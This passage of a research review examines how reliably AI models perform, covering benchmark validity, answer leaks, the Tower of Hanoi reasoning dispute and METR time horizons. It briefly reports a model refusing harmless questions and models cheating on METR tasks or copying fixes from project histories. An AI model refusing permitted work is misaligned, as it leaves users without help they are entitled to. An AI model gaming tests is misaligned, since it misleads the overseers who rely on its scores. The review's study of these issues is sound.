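This view largely concerns a different subject from the Princeton view that nobody can yet specify failures and conditions for agents, although the two seem to conflict. Rabanser and colleagues compare general-purpose models that could end up doing almost anything, whereas Pan and colleagues discuss a particular system in use, whose owner can decide what it is for and what it must never do.

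Pan and colleagues also warn against treating counts of incidents as rates, because a rate requires a measure of exposure, meaning how much the system was used. Their example is self-driving cars tested on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The events counted are "disengagements", in which a car leaves autonomous mode, not crashes. The mileage in the table is calculated from their figures.

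| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Zoox had about a quarter as many events as Waymo but seven times its rate.

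Trends need similar care. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as a simple random process would predict. When Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the decline from no change. The declines at Cruise (7% a month) and Pony AI (14%) remained distinguishable from no change after the same adjustment.

An AI agent's exposure could be measured in hours of work or number of tool calls. The Replit, Operator and New York incidents show that serious failures happen, but without exposure figures they don't show how often. A rise in reported incidents could come from worse agents, more use or better reporting. Benchmarks record exposure, so five violations in 78 attempts is a rate, but it applies only to simulated airline customers. Pan and colleagues found no public collection of field records that links agents'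 failures to their usage, software version and permissions.

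## Do the tests measure what they claim to measure?

An agent's violation rate with simulated airline customers matters to an airline only if real customers behave similarly. Similar doubts apply to most of the evidence about generative models, because all sides of the debate over failures rely on test scores. Errors in the answer key can lower a model's score, and seeing the answers in training can raise it, so a score may not reflect what the model can do.

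### From a score to a claim

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task (what the model has to do) and a metric (which turns the model's answers into a score).

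GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models give short answers, which are scored by exact match, the share of answers identical to the key. A score of 95% means that a model got 95% of these problems right. It doesn't by itself show how well the model reasons, because a model that reasons well may still make arithmetic errors or misread the story. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator to reduce arithmetic errors. Bean and colleagues would rather let every model answer with a formula that the scoring program calculates, so that scores don't depend on which models have a calculator.

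High scores on GSM8K can also mislead. Models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because GSM8K questions had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues still judge the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

### How researchers build benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reached these criteria through a systematic review. They started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and used a keyword search to narrow them to 2,189. GPT-4o mini selected 522 of these, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. In a check against human decisions on 50 articles, GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of 84%. Both dropping relevant articles and keeping irrelevant ones lower this score, so the review may have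 missed some benchmarks.

Two reviewers independently assessed each of 46 randomly chosen articles. Their average agreement was 0.524 on a version of kappa that allows for chance by the number of possible answers, q:

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

On a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.524 means the reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. That is only moderate agreement, though many of the questions call for judgement. The shares in the table are therefore less exact than their decimals make them look.

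| Feature of the benchmark | Share |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Has a contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Takes its questions only from convenience samples | 12.3% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Compares the models with people | 32.4% |
| Offers evidence of its construct validity | 53.4% |
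| Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Some qualities that benchmarks test, such as harmlessness, have no agreed definition. Two harmlessness benchmarks may rank the same models differently, and each ranking may be correct under its own benchmark's definition.

A convenience sample consists of whatever questions are at hand, such as an existing exam. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A good AIME score therefore can't be used to predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. The paper is unclear about how common convenience samples are. In the results section, Bean and colleagues report that "another" 27.0% of benchmarks used them in part, which would make 39.3% in all, but in their recommendations they treat 27.0% as the total.

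The lack of statistics matters most when scores are close. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way. A model that scores 84% may therefore be no better, although comparing the two models question by question would give a more precise answer.

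The review counts every benchmark once, however many people use it, and may leave out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It is therefore better evidence about academic practice than about the few tests cited most often in product launches.

Several of the checklist's eight recommendations bear on reliability. It advises researchers to include the same question in different wordings, keep some questions secret, report uncertainty, and sort errors by cause. It also advises letting a model retry when it gets only the format wrong, since 21.1% of benchmarks require a structured format such as JSON and a misplaced bracket doesn't show faulty reasoning. The checklist doesn't explicitly ask for repeated runs of each question, which are needed to calculate measures such as pass^k.

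### Shortcuts and perturbation tests

Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin, appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the questioner. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for similar cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained simple statistical classifiers on surface features of the questions, mainly counts of words and word pairs, which are useless for following an argument. The classifiers still predicted the correct answers well above chance on some benchmarks, but no better than chance on others.

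Pacchiardi and colleagues then compared these results with the answers of 44 language models. Some models did better on the questions that the classifiers got right, as they would if they used the same cues as the classifiers. But the pattern was uneven, and the researchers call it inconclusive. The study is evidence that some benchmarks can be passed without the ability they are meant to measure, but it is weaker evidence that language models pass them that way.

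A perturbation test checks for shortcuts more directly. The researcher changes details that shouldn't affect a problem's difficulty, such as the names in a story, and sees whether the model still succeeds. It should if it has learned the method, but it will fail if it has memorised the original answer. GSM-Symbolic (2024) made such tests well known, but Długosz and colleagues found that its altered problems contained larger numbers, which can make the arithmetic harder. Researchers therefore also need to check that a perturbation test measures what it claims to measure.

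More recent work has applied the idea to theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) covers GPT-5 and Claude, among other models. The experimenters tested Claude with and without thinking, because it was the only model whose thinking they could switch off entirely. They concluded that reasoning makes models more robust on these tasks. But reasoning doesn't remove the problem everywhere. Gemini 3.5 Flash still lost about an eighth of its accuracy on GAIA when the Princeton team reworded the tasks.

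### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Puzzles avoid some of the trouble with exam questions, because researchers can set the difficulty exactly and have a computer check every move. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, gave reasoning models four of them:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
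- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team tested five reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to almost zero at a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. Near that point the models also began writing fewer reasoning tokens, although most were well below their token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

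**Output limits.** The sharpest early reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions could not fit in the permitted output. To move n disks, a player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. The smallest number of moves, M(n), is therefore

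M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. For 15 disks that is 32,768 − 1, or 32,767 moves. Lawsen counts about ten tokens per move, so the list alone would take roughly 328,000 tokens, five times the limit of 64,000.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list at 99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
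| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% |

The objection is right about 15 disks, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves out everything above 12. But the objection doesn't explain the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. Some models did write that they were stopping to avoid a long answer. However, a shortage of space is a poor explanation for mistakes made early in a solution. In their response, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first hundred or so with ten.

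Small, steady errors are a better explanation for the collapse. The last column of the table assumes that a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. Its accuracy would seem to collapse between five and ten disks, even though its skill at a single move stayed the same. Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this idea by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which removes the random sampling of tokens. The model still collapsed, one disk earlier than before. Random sampling is therefore an unlikely cause, but a model can also make errors without it.

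Output limits do cause false collapses in accuracy on other tests. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), a test of chained logic problems, GPT-4o scored 98% with a familiar logical operator and 44% with an invented one. The researchers had allowed only 256 tokens per answer. When they raised the limit to 2,048, the score with the invented operator rose to 100%.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics. A more serious problem is that Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled the program from training. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. Their comparison is fair if the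 claim is about unaided reasoning, but someone who only needs the puzzle solved has no reason to forbid the program.

**Unsolvable puzzles.** River Crossing had a plainer fault. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds three, and marked the models wrong on them. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and says that the "puzzle dynamics shift" above that, which understates the problem. Its authors reply that most models had already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes just 11 moves.

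In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both disputed puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials per configuration. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model had little trouble when the boat held two, including on the three-pair puzzle that most of Apple's models had failed. It also reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The early failures therefore look like weaknesses of particular models rather than a limit on reasoning models in general.

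The 100-pair success is less impressive than it sounds, because the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty on its own. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, and repeating this 98 times before a final crossing solves the puzzle in 197 moves. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

For Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, so the model never had to write a long answer. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing. This is the best evidence in the dispute that some of the original failure was real, though it comes from one model and one puzzle.

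Later work has challenged the finding that models reduce their effort on hard problems. *SokoBench* (2026) tested three reasoning models on a planning puzzle set in corridors of increasing length. The models wrote more tokens as the corridors grew, often repeating the same step until they reached the output limit. Accuracy fell, as it had in the earlier work, so failure on long problems seems more general than the drop in effort.

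*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) treats the weakness as an engineering problem. MAKER, a system built around language models, solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake in any of its 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of doing this alone, a model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves. The result shows that a system can be reliable even if its component models aren't, but it provides little evidence about how well a single model reasons.

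### Errors that remain after cleaning

When the best models reach 90% or 95% on an older benchmark, researchers usually blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether that was true for fifteen benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for example, gives the number of cattle stalls first as ten and later as twenty.

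The table shows four of the benchmarks, with errors averaged over the models tested.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Errors per model before and after | Errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300, 273 | 18.8, 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300, 274 | 10.1, 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250, 164 | 56.2, 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200, 195 | 16.6, 15.0 | 10% |

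Cleaning removed most of the apparent failures on SVAMP and SQuAD2.0 but hardly any on Winograd. The old assumption about bad questions was thus right for some benchmarks and badly wrong for others. (The paper gives GSM8K's share of faulty questions as 5% in its introduction, but its own counts come to about 9%.)

None of the 24 models answered every cleaned question correctly. OpenAI's o1 came closest, with an average error rate of 0.75%. In one Winograd question, a person stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models, including o3-mini, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

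Vendrow and colleagues also found an error that a faulty question couldn't explain. Asked how many six-seat buses would carry 67 classes of 66 students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this error on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error counts are out of date. The method is still useful, but it misses a bad question if every model's answer matches the key. Even a perfect score on 200 cleaned questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

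### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself a cleaned benchmark. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a model passes if its code satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers per problem, and published the best 500 in August 2024. The set became a standard measure of progress in coding. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

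One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the problem description never mentions. In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one fault, but the tests check whether three were fixed.

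The 59.4% applies only to these hard problems. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, still well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% given on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. If the other 418 problems are sound, a model that solves all of them and none of the faulty ones scores 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

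The other reason was leaked answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the later software version that introduced it. Leaks help especially on unfair problems like this one, because remembering the original fix may be the only practical way to pass.

OpenAI looked for leaked answers by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some original fixes, in some cases word for word. This is good evidence that answers had leaked to all three developers. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were affected or how many points the leaks added, so its published evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful progress.

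How a test is set up also affects scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Epoch AI also deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix, so a model can't look it up.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI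 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers are right that 249 tasks are broken, only 65.9% of the benchmark is sound, so broken tasks must account for at least 14 percentage points of the top model's score. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept an incomplete fix, so faulty tests can make a model look better as well as worse.

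Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset if one exists. The second score would be particularly useful to buyers, who could see whether a model's lead depends on the doubtful questions.

### Failures that survive better tests

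Some reported failures disappear entirely with better tests. A model should not be marked as failing because it didn't solve an impossible river crossing, fit 32,767 moves into too small a space, or guess the name of a function. The evidence that models lose track in long, exact procedures holds up much better. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used problems such as Sudoku, with a program to check each answer against the rules. Most models were reliable at the two lowest levels of difficulty, erratic at the next two and poor from the fifth level up. Longer reasoning did not help at the higher levels, even when the models had large token budgets.

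Access to code greatly reduces this weakness but does not eliminate it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* describes an experiment in which researchers let small Qwen3 models run code for 31 steps and then switched it off. The models could still see all their earlier work, but they got the next step right at most 0.4% of the time, about the rate of random guessing.

Models also still make mistakes on short, simple questions, but how often depends heavily on the kind of question. *BrainBench* (2026) is a set of common-sense trick questions. Claude Opus 4.6 got 100% on those about counting and quantity but 73% on those that depend on an unstated physical constraint, where no model did better. On questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with extended thinking came last with 47%, while the much older GPT-4o mini came first with 73%. That reversal is weak evidence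 against newer models, because the percentages are consistent with only 15 answers per category, which would put the two models four answers apart.

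## Does reliability rise as ability rises?

A more able model isn't always more dependable. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-5.4 on questions about negation, and in the Princeton results, accuracy rose much more than reliability over about 24 months of releases. But both findings come from narrow tests. More evidence comes from very easy questions that researchers ask many times, and from long tasks that skilled people have timed.

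### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees some coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but not the task. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

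The strictest score requires a model to be right in four runs of each question in a family, or sixteen answers in all. Kelly and colleagues estimate the chance of this from the six runs:

family pass^4 = the product, over the four questions, of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where c is the number of correct answers to a question. This is a severe test. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right scores 5/15, or 33%, for that family. The most lenient score, family pass@4, requires only one right answer in sixteen, and every model reached at least 98.5%. The "gap" in the table is the lenient score minus the strict one.

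| Model | Tier | Right on a single try | Right in all sixteen | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Frontier | 97.8% | 92.4% | 7.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Frontier | 97.3% | 86.9% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Frontier | 96.8% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Frontier | 95.6% | 80.5% | 19.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Frontier | 93.4% | 73.7% | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Frontier | 91.2% | 63.0% | 36.2 |
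| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Fast | 87.1% | 56.8% | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Fast | 83.6% | 41.6% | 58.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Fast | 74.8% | 25.6% | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Fast | 68.7% | 18.6% | 80.1 |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 85.8% when every run of every variant had to be right. The gap between the two scores was 43 to 80 points for the small, fast models and 8 to 36 points for the larger ones, except the older Claude Fable 5.1, which had a gap of 50. A higher tier didn't guarantee a better score. Google's mid-range Neon did better than its flagship, Carbon, though their margins of error overlap. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than the cheaper Sonnet 5.5, largely because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

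Much of the gap between single-try and strict scores follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 97.8% of the time would get sixteen independent answers all right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than that because its errors cluster on a few questions. Comparing strict scores in points also exaggerates the differences between models. Opus 5.5 trails Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on the strict score, but its failure rate is four times Astra's on the first measure and about five times on the second.

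The pattern is similar across successive versions of the same model. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, failures on a single try fell by 54% and failures on the strict score by 48%. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, single-try failures fell by 31% and strict-score failures by 54%. These figures are not evidence that reliability on easy questions lags behind accuracy.

### Where extra reasoning helped

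Kelly and colleagues also ran the models at different reasoning settings. With little reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra failed 5.1% of single tries, and at its highest setting it failed 2.2%. At both settings, it would fail an estimated 2.1% of questions four times out of four. Extra reasoning removed nearly all of its occasional errors, but not the errors it made every time.

More reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. This limits how much reasoning can raise the overall score, because visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers.

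Models often got most of the benefit of reasoning at a low setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% without reasoning, 36.6% at the low setting and 44.7% at the high setting. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at its low setting as at its highest.

### Why the scores aren't everyday failure rates

Kelly and colleagues chose questions to expose models' errors. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they picked the variants in the same way with a panel of seven models. They later dropped one variant from each family, usually the one that models passed most often if none had a fault. Models are therefore likely to have a much higher error rate on these questions than on easy questions in general. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, though, so the selection by panel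 didn't target those models.

The human standard is also imperfect. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers kept only those that at least three solved. Even on these questions, a single human attempt was right 90.8% of the time, lower than the single-try scores of most of the 18 models. The researchers did not ask people to repeat the questions or try the variants, so the strict score has no human equivalent.

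Some variants also seem to be harder than others. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, while the other three questions together accounted for 11, although the researchers had checked that all four used the same logic. The models may share a weakness that this variant exposes, but a failure that nearly every model makes in most runs isn't good evidence of erratic behaviour.

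### How METR measures long tasks

Most of these questions take a person a minute or two. For longer work, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task it completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. Where reliable human times are not available, METR uses estimates.

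Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table gives METR's figures as of October 2026, from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column is calculated from them.

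| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

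METR now estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, much faster than its original estimate of about every seven months since 2019. It finds a very similar trend for the 80% horizon. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold and the 80% horizon 3.8-fold.

If both horizons grow at the same rate, agents become more reliable on any task of a fixed length. On the fitted curves, the chance of completing a one-hour task was about 77% for Opus 4.5 and 91% for Mythos Preview. But the ratio between the horizons hasn't clearly shrunk.

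These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable, because only five of its 228 tasks are that long. The estimates also depend on how METR scores cheating. It put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and it endorsed neither number.

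The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

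The 80% figures are also weak because a few failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. METR also gave every model the same slope, β, which forces the ratio between the two horizons to be the same for all models. This version predicted results on unseen tasks better than any alternative, including the standard curve. The data therefore provide no good evidence that the ratio differs between models or that it is improving.

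### A constant chance of failure

Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and a failure at any step ends the attempt. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate declines like the amount of a radioactive substance:

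P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon, h, is then the agent's half-life, and the longest task it completes with probability p is h × log₂(1/p). For an agent that completes 10-hour tasks half the time, the formula predicts 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 3.2 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes.

The model also predicts that the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon. All six ratios in the table are higher, from 4.3 to 10.3, so the agents were less reliable on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. METR's choice of curve may account for some of this. For example, in the altered data for Opus 4.6, which exclude every failure on the easiest tasks, the ratio drops from 10 to roughly 4, still above 3.1.

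Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate stays constant as a task goes on if k = 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading ones. For people, it was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the failure rate probably isn't constant and estimated that k is typically about 0.6 for agents.

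The table applies the formula to a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A falling failure rate means more success on long tasks but less on short ones. The 99% figure for people can't be taken literally, since it would mean that skilled professionals fail more than 1% of one-second jobs, so the formula evidently breaks down at that extreme. METR's curve fits the data about as well, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long, so no one knows how long a task current agents can complete 99% of the time.

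### Whether agents repair their errors

A common reply to the constant-rate model is that agents can notice a mistake and fix it. A programming agent whose code fails a test can read the error message and try again, so one bad step doesn't have to end the attempt. Hamilton interprets the falling failure rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, and suggests that people do this better.

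The data don't settle whether agents repair their mistakes, because METR records whether an attempt succeeded but not when it went wrong. Hamilton infers the failure rate by comparing tasks of different lengths. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same falling failure rate without any repair. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the rest. It fails about 25% of one-hour tasks, but over the next nine hours its failure rate averages only about 5% an hour, because it fails most of the hard tasks early.

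METR's results contain such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents do fix some of their mistakes, but k doesn't measure how often. To find out, researchers would have to find the first error in each attempt and check whether the agent recovered from it.

Hamilton found no relation between k and model size. Larger models failed less often overall, but their failure rates didn't fall more steeply as tasks got longer. The estimates for individual models are noisy, so this is only weak evidence that better models aren't improving at repair.

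### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how the character of errors changes as models grow. They divided each model's error into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "incoherence". The steady agent always fails the same half of its tasks, so all of its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The coin-flip agent has an even chance of success on every task, so half of its error is variance and its incoherence is 0.5.

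Researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, using exam questions, coding problems and safety questions. Errors were more random on questions that needed longer reasoning. Harder questions might simply produce more random errors, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual for that question had more random errors than shorter runs, although their accuracy was similar. In coding, the same was true of runs with more actions.

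The Qwen3 models, which go up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall as they got larger, but the kind of errors that remained depended on how hard the questions were. On easy questions, a growing share of the remaining errors were systematic. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining errors became more random, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy.

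A model can become more reliable even as its incoherence rises. When the only outcomes are pass and fail, a model that succeeds with probability p on a task has a variance of p(1 − p) and a total error of 1 − p. Its incoherence, the ratio of the first to the second, is therefore p. If its success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the model becomes more reliable and its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which means its remaining failures are harder to predict.

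Humanity's First Exam is consistent with the finding for easy questions and covers much newer models. About half of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's failures on a single try came from questions it would be expected to fail on four tries out of four, compared with about 95% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The best model's errors on easy questions are thus mostly repeatable, so a developer can find and study them.

Repetition reduces random errors more easily than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias didn't change. Averaging works for exam questions but not for many agent tasks, because an agent can't repeat an action such as issuing a refund and average the results.

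### Why the studies disagree

The Princeton team found that reliability improved only slightly as accuracy climbed, whereas METR's two horizons have grown together and Google's strict score has improved roughly in step with single-try accuracy. The findings differ mainly because Princeton's metrics largely separate reliability from success, so additional successes do little to raise a model's reliability score. METR's 80% horizon and Google's strict score count only correct results, so they rise almost automatically when a model becomes more able. These two measures are more relevant to someone choosing a model for a particular job. The Princeton scores are more informative about whether a user can tell in advance which attempts will fail.

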